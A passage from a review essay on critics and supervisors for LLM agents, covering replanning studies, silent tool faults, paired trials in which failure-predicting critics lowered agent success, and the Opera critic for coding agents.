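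Every strategy also received a list of the unavailable bookings, so no critic had to detect them. The results are most relevant to agents that get reliable notices, such as a cancellation message from an airline.

### Replanning and the quality of the first plan

The value of replanning also depends on how often the first plan fails. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, using a simulated robot arm that opens drawers, moves blocks and switches on lights. Its planner generates a series of eight images showing how the scene should look at successive points in the task, and the executor moves the arm to match each image in turn. If the robot finishes the series without completing the task, the planner generates a new series from the current scene.

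ORCHID, a training method, has the robot attempt many tasks, keeps the successful attempts and trains both modules on them. The experiments tested the robot with and without replanning, both before this training and after three rounds of it.

| Robot | Success without replanning | Success with replanning | Gain | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ORCHID | 83.3% | 89.8% | 6.5 points | 39% |
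| After three rounds | 92.1% | 95.2% | 3.1 points | 39% |

The gain from replanning halved after training because the robot had fewer failures to recover from. Grislain and colleagues conclude that the improved robot relies less on replanning, but replanning was just as effective when the robot needed it. The last column, calculated from their success rates, shows that it recovered about 39% of failures both before training (6.5 of every 16.7) and afterwards (3.1 of every 7.9).

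This is the p·r term of the recovery–disruption condition, with almost no effect from the other term. The simulator signals when a task is complete and the robot stops at once, so it never replans a finished task. The disruption rate is therefore zero by design, which would not be true if a fallible critic replaced the signal. The experiment compares full replanning with no replanning, so it does not show whether a smaller repair would have recovered from the same failures.

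A separate test shows that making a planner's plans more realistic can hurt performance if the executor has learned to work with the old planner. Grislain and colleagues retrained the planner on images of scenes the executor had reached, but left the executor unchanged. The new plans were easier to reach, yet the average number of tasks completed in a row fell from 2.69 to 2.45. When they retrained both modules, the average rose to 2.89.

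### Confining replanning to one sub-task

In the remaining experiments, the supervisor is not told about every failure. *Beyond Entangled Planning* describes Task-Decoupled Planning, in which the supervisor is a language model that judges after every action whether the current sub-task is complete, needs more steps or has failed. It must detect problems from the agent's observations.

The supervisor first divides the task into a graph of sub-tasks. The planner and executor work on one sub-task at a time and receive only the results of the earlier sub-tasks it depends on. If something goes wrong, the planner revises only the plan for that sub-task. In one example, the agent finds no return flight from Peoria to Colorado Springs on the planned date, so it looks for other transport without reopening the hotel search. The supervisor can also revise the graph after each batch of sub-tasks, so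 the agent can fix problems that no local plan can solve, such as a badly chosen city.

The main comparison is with Plan-and-Act, an agent that responds to problems by revising its plan for the whole task. The second is with ReAct, which has no overall plan. The tests used 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that gives credit for partial progress.

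| Test and model | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | Task-Decoupled Planning | Output tokens saved compared with Plan-and-Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72% | 57% | 73% | 82.4% |
| HotpotQA accuracy, GPT-4o | 73% | 48% | 69% | 82.1% |
| ScienceWorld score, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 74.5% |
| ScienceWorld score, GPT-4o | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 70.4% |

Task-Decoupled Planning did better than Plan-and-Act in all four comparisons and used far fewer output tokens. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, for example, it averaged about 1,750 output tokens per question, compared with nearly 10,000 for Plan-and-Act. This fits the idea that revising a whole plan makes a model reconsider many decisions that were fine.

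However, the agents also differ in how they divide the task and how much history they show the model. The experiment has no version of Task-Decoupled Planning that replans globally, so it does not isolate the effect of local replanning. The token counts omit the models' input, which is often most of the text an agent processes. ReAct, which has no plan to revise, did about as well, so part of the benefit of local replanning may have come from avoiding the harm done by global plans.

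A third test, TravelPlanner, requires itineraries that satisfy many constraints. Task-Decoupled Planning had the highest average score with both models, but that average includes credit for partial success. Out of 120 requests, it produced one fully correct itinerary with DeepSeek and none with GPT-4o, while Plan-and-Act produced one with DeepSeek and three with GPT-4o. The agents did too poorly on this test to show which way of replanning works better.

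### New plans on live websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, asked whether replanning makes an agent's plan more like one a person would write, and whether it helps the agent succeed. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's nearest branch and setting it as the user's home store.

The planner lists sub-goals, and the executor tries to achieve them by clicking, typing and following links. After each attempt, a checker model compares the page and the action history with the sub-goal's intended result. If a sub-goal keeps failing, the planner can replan once. It continues from the last completed sub-goal if it judges the old plan salvageable, and otherwise starts again. This resembles a critic's choice between local repair and full replanning, except that the planner makes it.

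One round of replanning substantially raised the shares of sub-goals and tasks completed when GPT-5-nano ran the agent, but it barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-nano's revised plans were also less similar to human plans than its original ones. In ordinary-language plans, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. In plans written in a PDDL-based format, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps with no counterpart rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

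Some of those missing steps may not have been mistakes. The planner had instructions to omit completed steps when it continued an old plan, so a good continuation could look incomplete next to a full human plan. The revised plans also drew on what the agent had learned from the site. If a menu does not work, a plan that avoids it is better than one a person wrote before visiting the page. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor way for a critic to judge a revision.

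In one failed run, the agent had to find deals for a particular amusement park. It tried and failed three times to select the park from a menu, and the checker correctly reported that the sub-goal was unfinished. The human plan was to go to the park's own page instead. This kind of alternative can come from replanning but not from another retry.

But many failures were in the execution, such as repeatedly clicking on the wrong element, and a new plan can do little to fix those. The GPT-5-nano agent finished only 36.4% of the tasks even when given plans based on human annotations. When it ran its own plans, about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page.

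The checker in this study had to detect failures without being told about them. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 41 (82%), but they did not report how many of the nine errors were false alarms and how many were missed failures. A model also judged final success, and it agreed with people in 43 of 50 cases.

The study does not establish whether repair or replanning works better, because it does not report success separately for continued plans and new ones. It also did not give the original plan a second attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra try.

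### Announced and silent tool failures

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied how visible a failure was and what it took to fix it. Their ToolMaze benchmark has 400 tasks that require a chain of simulated tools, for example to look up a share price, convert it into euros and email the result. Each task runs once normally and once with each of four kinds of fault.

An announced fault returns an error message, such as "404". A silent fault returns a normal-looking answer with wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind may be temporary or permanent. If the fault is temporary, calling the tool again works. If it is permanent, the agent must find another way to do the task with the available tools, or stop if there isn't one. The benchmark therefore tests both retrying and a form of replanning.

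There was no separate critic, so the agent learned of announced faults from error messages and had to notice silent ones by itself. The table shows the average share of faults that nine models handled correctly when their prompt warned that tools might fail and explained how to respond. A correct response to a fault counts even if the agent later failed the task for another reason.

| | Temporary fault (retry) | Permanent fault (find another route or stop) |
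|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Agents were good at retrying after an error message but much worse at handling other faults. Even when they were told about the failure, they handled fewer than 40% of the faults that required a different approach or a decision to stop. The high repair rates in the travel experiment came partly from programs designed to search for alternatives, whereas these agents had to find alternatives themselves.

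The table also gives a rough estimate of how often agents notice silent faults, if we assume they handle a silent fault they have noticed as well as an announced one. The estimate is 28/81, or about a third, for temporary faults and 18/38, or a little under half, for permanent ones. *Hell or High Water* (2025), another benchmark of recovery from outside failures, cites earlier work in which models often detected silent tool errors but still failed to recover from them. If that also happened in ToolMaze, agents noticed more silent faults than this estimate suggests.

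The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a silent temporary fault from 6.75% to 43.25%. It is easy to add, but Zhu, Ma and colleagues designed it for tasks that contained a fault. They did not test whether it also causes false alarms by making agents distrust correct answers.

Larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Across six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points in the share of faults handled. Six models from different developers are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that a larger executor would still need a critic.

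A critic that detected every silent fault and raised no false alarms would, at best, turn silent faults into announced ones. Judging by the table, that would raise the share of temporary faults handled from 28% to 81%, but the share of permanent faults handled only from 18% to 38%, unless the critic could also suggest another route.

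## Paired trials that count the tasks a critic saves and spoils

Real critics also raise false alarms. Paired trials, which run the same tasks with and without the critic, count both the tasks it saves and those it spoils. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev and colleagues ran such trials with three agents on three benchmarks. Their main finding was that a critic can score very well at predicting failure and still make an agent fail more often.

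### A small critic with two ways to intervene

The critic is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model small enough to run at every step with little delay. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA and GAIA. They labelled each step with the final outcome of its run, so the first step of a failed run counted as a failure even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The critic outputs only a probability that the run will fail, without a reason or a suggested correction.

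On tasks outside the training data, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. This is the chance that it gives a higher failure probability to a random step from a failed run than to a random step from a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, so the score is less certain than it would be with 1,372 independent samples.

When the predicted probability of failure exceeds 0.6, the system intervenes in one of two ways. *Rollback* undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. *Append* leaves the action in place and adds a message with the critic's prediction of failure and a request to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested four versions, using each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which are rescaled to correct overconfidence. Agents had 15 actions per task, and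 the critic could intervene at most three times.

The agents used Qwen-3-8B and two larger models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, 30 tasks from GAIA and 202 from ALFWorld, usually three times in each condition. The critic's training data contained nothing from ALFWorld.

### Large losses and one small gain

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic, four versions | Change in points |
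|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% | −3.6 to 0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
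| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No version of the critic improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance, but the other two agents' losses are less certain. The paper estimates that its trials could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA and 12 on GAIA. GAIA had only 30 tasks, and GLM's success rate on them without the critic ranged from 23% to 43% between runs.

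The best result on ALFWorld was 52 successes in 606 attempts, compared with 35 without the critic. If the warnings had no effect, a gain this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. This was the best of four versions, and the usual correction for that requires 1.25% or less. If 1.4% is the uncorrected figure, the gain narrowly misses significance. Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size, which seems right.

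MiniMax's collapse on HotPotQA came largely from unanswered questions, whose share rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Typically, an intervention led the agent to start a new search, which triggered another intervention, until the agent ran out of steps. A higher step limit might have saved some of these runs.

The paper attributes the difference between GLM and MiniMax partly to calibration, which cut interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task for GLM but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. Calibration cannot be the main reason, because with uncalibrated rollback GLM received nearly as many interventions as MiniMax and its success rate on HotPotQA did not change. The two models evidently respond very differently to the same interruption.

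The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions are harder to trust than its success rates, which it lists for each run. The counts give MiniMax a disruption rate of 35% across HotPotQA and GAIA. But its success rate on HotPotQA fell 25.5 points from 64%, which requires a loss of at least 40% of its successes, and the GAIA results require a loss of at least 64%. For Qwen and GLM, the counts include more recoveries than disruptions, which would mean the critic helped. The text also gives MiniMax's disruption rate as 7.3 times its recovery rate, while the ratio from the counts is 2.9.

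### Size, threshold, wording and timing

To test whether a better critic would have avoided the losses, Vasudev and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter critic in four configurations. The best reached an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's 0.936, which they attribute to the limited variety of the training data. They did not let the larger critics intervene in any runs. The result is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model that judges the work without this training and can explain its verdict.

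They then varied the threshold for intervening from 0.4 to 0.9, using Qwen on HotPotQA. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, compared with 57% without a critic. The best threshold was 0.7, but the differences between thresholds are mostly noise. At 0.6, for example, success was 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main trial, which used the same setting.

The wording of the warning also mattered less than the model that received it. Removing the text while keeping the intervention changed success by one to three points, with the direction depending on the agent. In a more elaborate version, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation of why its action might fail. This raised Qwen's success with append from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanation used no new evidence, so after a false alarm the model had to produce reasons to doubt a correct answer, and these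 may have led MiniMax to abandon correct answers.

The most revealing test replaced the critic's timing with simple rules, again for Qwen on HotPotQA with rollback.

| When the system intervenes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic predicts failure above 0.6 | 51.0% |
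| When the critic predicts failure above 0.7 | 54.0% |

The critic did only two points better than random interventions at the same rate. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, and the critic's predictions barely helped identify the runs that needed help.

### Why a high accuracy score can mislead

An AUROC of 0.94 doesn't ensure that a critic times its interventions much better than chance, partly because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks runs, not how often it intervenes. In one HotPotQA test, the critic used all three interventions on 78 of the 100 questions. Qwen alone would have failed only 42 of the 100, so the critic must have interrupted it on at least 36 of the 58 questions it could have answered unaided.

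*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), a reply to this line of research, points out that a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks. In its example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor based only on which task is harder has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. But it cannot distinguish the attempts at a given task that will fail from those that will succeed, as a critic must do before it intervenes.

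Across 80,036 runs by coding agents, predicting failure from each task's failure rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.945, about the same as the critic's. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task by the same agent, predictors that used the first few turns mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found a similar pattern with seven more recent models. A score based on how many other models failed an issue reached 0.92, while predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.62.

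Neither paper tested the critic from *The Intervention Paradox*. That critic was trained and tested on a mix of HotPotQA and the much harder GAIA, so it could have scored well above chance just by recognising the type of task. This would explain why its timing was barely better than random. It would also make the paradox less surprising, because the critic may have been poor at judging individual runs despite scoring well overall.

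Run-specific signs of failure become clearer with time, at least for weak agents. For a group of Llama models, AUROC within the same task rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that abandoning runs early saves enough computation to be worthwhile only when this AUROC reaches 0.84 to 0.93. Warning an agent and letting it continue is less drastic than abandoning the run, so critics may not need as high an AUROC.

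### Interruptions at the first step

Vasudev and colleagues traced the HotPotQA losses to questions that the agent answered correctly at once without the critic. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

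The critic's interruptions in effect prompted the agent to do more research, which sometimes corrected wrong guesses but also unsettled right ones. For example, when asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter. After three interventions, it looked up the facts and answered correctly.

The paper's appendix attributes every disruption on every benchmark to tasks that the agent would have completed within its first two steps. That can't be true of the disruptions the pilot recorded on ALFWorld, where finding an object and moving it takes several actions. The late-only rule removed all early interventions but still scored four points below the agent alone on HotPotQA. That gap may be noise, but it doesn't support the claim that early interventions caused all the harm.

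Vasudev and colleagues recommend that critics intervene only after the agent has taken at least two steps, which they estimate recovers two to three points on tasks that agents usually complete. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor for long runs that cannot stop an agent before step 50. But on ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions eliminated Qwen's gain from the critic. Its success rate was 5.8% with append, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% with rollback.

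An agent cannot finish a household task of hundreds of steps at the first step, so this kind of damage should almost disappear on such tasks. The same problem could arise at the end of each sub-task, for example if the critic tells the robot to try again after it has already put a mug on the desk. Long tasks also give the critic many more chances to raise a false alarm. The 15-action trials therefore cannot show whether critics do more or less harm over long tasks.

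### Choosing between two finished runs

The paper also estimates in two ways how much a perfect critic could gain on HotPotQA. In the first, the critic intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail. In the second, the agent answers every question twice without interruption, and a perfect judge picks the better answer.

| Agent | Failure rate alone | Points gained with perfect failure prediction | Points gained with perfect choice between two runs |
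|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 4.0 | 11.0 |

The paper's text gives a higher range for the second method, 11 to 17 points, but the results table supports only 6.7 to 11.0.

With perfect failure prediction, the disruption rate is zero and the gain is p·r. Dividing each gain by the agent's failure rate gives recovery rates of 18%, 16% and 11%. The maximum gain is low because undoing one action and trying again seldom turns a failing run into a success. A critic that told the agent what to fix might achieve a much larger gain, so these limits apply to rollback rather than to criticism in general.

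Choosing between finished runs avoids disruption, but it helps only if the choice is good. When Vasudev and colleagues had their critic choose, it picked the successful run in 9 of the 19 cases where one run had succeeded and the other had failed. This is no better than chance, though 19 cases are very few. The method also doubles the computation and requires a task that the agent can safely do twice, such as writing a patch.

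The extra attempt itself helps. Shi and Assunção calculated that sending every failed software issue to a second model would raise success by 6.9 points over the best single model, if failures were detected perfectly. Choosing the most promising model for each issue in advance gained only 0.4 points. In a separate set of repeated runs with older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue. A retry can fix failures that come from this variation, but a predictor that mainly flags hard issues will trigger retries where they are least likely to work.

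#### How much changes without any critic

The same randomness complicates counting recoveries and disruptions. If each of two Qwen runs succeeds on 57% of questions and at least one succeeds on 68% (57 + 11), then both succeed on 46% and exactly one succeeds on 22%. So for every 100 questions, rerunning Qwen without a critic would turn about 11 of its 43 failures into successes and 11 of its 57 successes into failures, which would look like a recovery rate of 26% and a disruption rate of 19%.

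In the HotPotQA run from the theory section, the critic's rates were 17% and 19%. Many of those changes could therefore have come from giving the agent another try rather than from the critic itself. Vasudev and colleagues matched the starting conditions of each pair of runs, but the runs diverge after the first intervention, and chance can then affect the outcome. This does not bias the net change in success rate, but it means that recoveries do not always come from the critic catching an error, nor disruptions from bad advice. A trial could separate the critic's effect from chance by adding a second set of runs without the critic.

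### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues suggest running the pilot described in the theory section on 50 to 100 tasks and turning the critic on only if the failure rate exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin. If d is larger than r, they recommend choosing between finished runs instead.

Their pilot on ALFWorld correctly indicated that rollback would help but overestimated the gain at 4.7 points. The full trial of 202 tasks showed gains of 1.1 points with calibration and 2.1 without. The pilot tasks were probably easier, since Qwen alone succeeded on 10.7% of attempts in the pilot and only 5.8% in the full trial.

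A 50-task pilot is most useful for detecting serious harm. Suppose an agent completes 30 of the 50 tasks alone and the critic spoils three of them. The estimated disruption rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%, which is too wide to show whether the critic lowers the success rate by a few points or not at all. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would be much easier to detect, since it would mean about 13 fewer successes out of 50. Vasudev and colleagues likewise see the pilot as mainly useful for identifying when not to intervene.

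A high failure rate alone does not justify a critic. In another experiment, Qwen had one chance to write a patch for each of 30 software issues, with no tools and no way to run tests. It failed 90% of the time. Warnings left its success rate at 10.0%, and the rate was 7.8% with rollback, a difference well within the noise. Qwen had no new information to use in another attempt, so it could only guess again.

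Designers should repeat the pilot whenever they change the agent's model. Duan and colleagues found that, on tasks where every model they compared made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4% of its errors without help, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8%. So when a critic interrupts the newer model, the model is more likely to have been about to recover on its own.

The pilot measures only the critic's overall effect, although a critic may help with some actions and harm others. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) address this by randomising reviews within each run. Whenever the agent proposes an action that a reviewer could check, the system randomly decides whether to review it, then lets the agent continue and records the final outcome. Comparing outcomes for reviewed and unreviewed actions of the same type estimates the effect of reviewing that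 type, including its effects on later steps.

In a simulated customer-service job, the critic's reviews raised the success rate for several kinds of order handling. In ToolSandbox, a more general test of tool use, the effects varied by agent and by skill, and some reviews appeared to do harm. A designer could use such results to decide which tasks the critic reviews, for example cancellations but not address look-ups, instead of turning it on or off for all of them.

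### Refine needs a diagnosis

The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* most resembles one that can only return "retry". It never identifies a fault, and no planner revises the plan after its warning. Critics that return "refine" or "replan" can also disrupt sound work, but their recovery rates could be much higher because they can supply the information that this critic's warnings lacked.

*RIPPLE* (2026) tested how critiques affect a coding agent by restarting it from the same point, with the same code and remaining budget, and changing only the critique. Compared with no critique, a full diagnosis with a direction for the repair raised the share of runs that recovered within eight turns by 23.1 percentage points. A generic critique of similar length and style raised it by only 2.2 points. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points and raised the rate of newly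 failing tests by 12.1 points. The agent had been trained to use critiques, so other agents might gain less from a good one.

A generic critique, the closest match to the warnings Vasudev and colleagues used, also had almost no effect here. In the same experiment, delaying the critique reduced recovery by 16.9 points. Waiting makes sense for a suspected fault, but a critic that has found the fault should report it at once.

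Two other studies also found that specific advice works better. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), telling an agent which part of its tool call was doubtful raised its recovery rate from about 24% to 37% on familiar tools and from about 20% to 29% on new ones, though most runs still failed to recover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that naming the failing tests once helped coding agents as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. However, repair rounds also made agents break working code more often, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

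A refine verdict is safest when it responds to an error that anyone can check. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without execution feedback. The feedback returned errors and tool results and allowed up to three retries. Adding it never lowered a score by five points or more in 96 matched comparisons, but it mainly repaired failures that had left a visible sign. On SQuAD, a reading test, it rescued 76.9% of failures with an error signal and 1.3% of those without, and nearly all the rescues corrected the answer's format. Such feedback avoids most of the harm that Vasudev and colleagues found, but it misses failures that give no error signal, which are the ones designers most want a critic to catch.

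For those failures, the critic has to rely on judgment, and the agent needs some protection against false alarms. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 to study agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. Requiring agents to find new evidence in their workspace before deleting or reversing verified work cut this over-correction by about 69%. Blocking irreversible actions cut it by about 72%, but agents accepted more of the false accusations than under the evidence rule. Both remedies suit a refine verdict because they still let the agent make corrections it can justify.

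### Replan needs stronger evidence

The closest experiment to a replication, by Xiao and colleagues, also tested a simple form of replanning. In their branched ALFWorld runs, the model always chose its most probable output, which removes most of the chance variation between paired runs. Besides the refresh described earlier, they tried a refresh with the result hidden and an instruction to replan from the information already available. The table shows the change in success rate across 67 tasks.

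| Intervention | Agent has correct information | Agent received outdated information four actions earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh | −9.0 points | +13.4 points |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 points | +10.5 points |
| Replan from existing information | −14.9 points | +1.5 points |

Replanning spoiled the most sound runs and saved the fewest faulty ones. An agent that replans from outdated information will probably repeat the same mistake in the new plan. The hidden refresh saved eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh saved, which again shows that an interruption can matter more than its content.

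This instruction went to the agent itself, so a separate planner that receives a diagnosis might still replan better. MobiAgent's planner, for example, gets current images and the critic's evidence, and its replans gained far more in the ablation. But discarding a sound plan risks more completed work than turning a camera does. A critic should therefore require stronger evidence for replan than for refine, and pass that evidence to the planner. If the critic predicts a high probability of failure but cannot identify the cause, gathering more information is a better first response than making a new plan.

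## Trials of critics for coding and tool-using agents

In the trials by Vasudev and colleagues, a critic that only warned of failure usually made agents perform worse. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for coding agents that is designed to avoid this. It often gives no advice. When it does, it screens the advice before the agent receives it and then checks whether the advice solved the problem.

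### How Opera screens its advice

Opera sits between a coding agent and the language model that runs it. The agent sends its requests as usual, and Opera can add one message to a request before forwarding it. Opera's critic reads the run so far but cannot open files or run tests. If the critic times out or gives an unreadable answer, Opera forwards the request unchanged.

The critic reviews the work every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also reviews the work when the agent repeats an action three times, has three failed commands in a row, takes six actions without a successful edit, or tries to finish. Without these triggers, an agent might repeat a failing command several times before the next scheduled review. The scheduled reviews are there to catch problems the triggers would miss, such as an agent making successful edits to the wrong file.

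Most of Opera's reviews end with the verdict *continue*, its version of pass, and in nearly all settings fewer than a third of reviews produced any advice. When the critic objects, it writes a note about a single problem, which must fit one of nine categories, such as a violated requirement or a claim of completion without enough evidence. The note includes evidence, the location, the required change, and a criterion for when the problem counts as solved. The critic asks the agent to work the correction into its current plan, so the note is a refine verdict, and Opera has no replan verdict.

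Simple rules discard any note that repeats advice from the last six turns or refers to hidden tests. A second call to the critic's model then audits the remaining notes, checking that the evidence supports the diagnosis, that the correction is necessary, and that the criterion could show whether the problem is solved. The audit can accept or reject a note but not rewrite it.

After the agent receives the note, Opera tracks separately whether the agent attempted the correction and whether the problem is gone. Only one note can be open at a time, and the critic can revise its advice but not the criterion. The note closes only when another audit finds evidence such as test output.

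In one case, an agent had to improve the error message that a web browser displays when it cannot start another program. The agent attached the new message to the wrong type of error, so a missing program would still have produced the old message. The critic pointed this out and the agent moved the message, but a test showed that a required hint was still missing. The critic's note therefore stayed open, even though the agent had followed its advice. The critic then traced the missing hint to a text comparison that was too strict. The agent fixed the comparison, and the note closed after a test run displayed the full message. Without the critic, the agent failed this task in all three attempts.

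### Opera against four other critics

Mei and colleagues compared Opera with an unaided agent and four other critics. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, and all five critics used GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. SWE-PRM and SWE-Search judge work in progress. SWE-PRM checks recent steps against a list of common inefficiencies, while SWE-Search scores the latest action and comments on it. LLM-as-verifier and Agentic Rubrics judge the solution when the agent tries to finish or stops making edits. LLM-as-verifier scores the solution from 1 to 20, and Agentic Rubrics writes a list of requirements for each task and checks the solution against it.

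The tests used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro (which require changes to real software projects), and 113 long engineering tasks from DeepSWE. The table gives the mean success rate and the standard deviation across runs.

| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% ± 1.7 | 75.3% ± 1.2 | 32.4% ± 1.0 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9% ± 3.2 | 77.7% ± 2.5 | 36.6% ± 3.1 |
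| SWE-Search | 70.0% ± 4.7 | 77.3% ± 3.8 | 38.6% ± 4.4 |
| LLM-as-verifier | 71.2% ± 2.6 | 78.7% ± 2.3 | 38.9% ± 2.3 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9% ± 4.5 | 78.3% ± 3.2 | 39.5% ± 2.8 |
| Opera | 73.8% ± 2.3 | 79.3% ± 3.5 | 41.3% ± 3.1 |

Every critic raised the average on every benchmark. With Opera, the agent completed about seven more tasks per run on Terminal-Bench and ten more on DeepSWE, and both gains are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain of four tasks on SWE-Bench Pro is less certain.

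Opera had the highest average on all three benchmarks, but its leads over the next-best critic were within the spread between runs. It led Agentic Rubrics by 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.8 on DeepSWE, and LLM-as-verifier by 0.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. If each figure averages three runs, as in the paper's ablations, these leads amount to 5 more successes in 267 attempts, 6 more in 339 and 2 more in 300, respectively. The trial is good evidence that a critic helps this agent, but it does not establish that Opera is better than the next-best critics.

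The rival critics were also tested outside the settings they were designed for. SWE-Search ran without the search over alternative solutions that its scores were meant to guide, and LLM-as-verifier and Agentic Rubrics were built to choose between finished solutions. However, SWE-PRM and SWE-Search used Opera's review schedule, which may have helped them. The unaided agent received no extra attempts or computation to match the critics' model calls, so some of the gain over it may have come from the extra computation.

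Opera's two audits, which screen new notes and check that old ones were really resolved, seem to matter more than the other details of its design. When Mei and colleagues removed both, success fell from 73.8% to 68.5% on Terminal-Bench, slightly below all four rivals, and from 41.3% to 36.9% on DeepSWE. It fell by only one point on SWE-Bench Pro. The audits therefore account for about two-thirds of Opera's gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. The experiment does not show which audit produced the benefit. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, most proposed notes reached the agent, so if screening new notes was responsible, the few it stopped must have been unusually harmful.

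The nine categories matter less. Opera kept more than half of its gain on every benchmark when the critic could use only the three categories about edits, or only the other six.

### Weak agents, strong agents and self-critique

Opera also raised the success rates of three other agents, except that Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest, solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without the critic. On the other benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B gained the most of any agent, 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little where it already did well but much more on DeepSWE. Muse Glimmer-30B's success rate on DeepSWE nearly tripled, but it started so low that the gain in points was limited.

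This pattern fits the recovery–disruption condition, in which the p·r term is small if an agent rarely fails or cannot carry out the advice.

Mei and colleagues also counted how often Opera rescued tasks that the agent never solved alone and how often it harmed tasks that the agent always solved. Both rates were higher for stronger agents, possibly because they act on advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong. False alarms are therefore a bigger problem for strong agents than assumed in the theory section, since a strong agent has more successes to lose and the critic in this trial was also more likely to spoil each one. Even so, among runs that received notes, all four agents succeeded more often than expected for the agent alone.

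As in the paired trials, some of these rescues and harms are probably due to chance. For example, an agent that solves a task 30% of the time will fail it three times in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³), and if it then succeeded with the critic, that would count as a rescue. The counts also leave out tasks that the agent solved only sometimes, so they are better evidence of how agents differ than of the recovery and disruption rates themselves.

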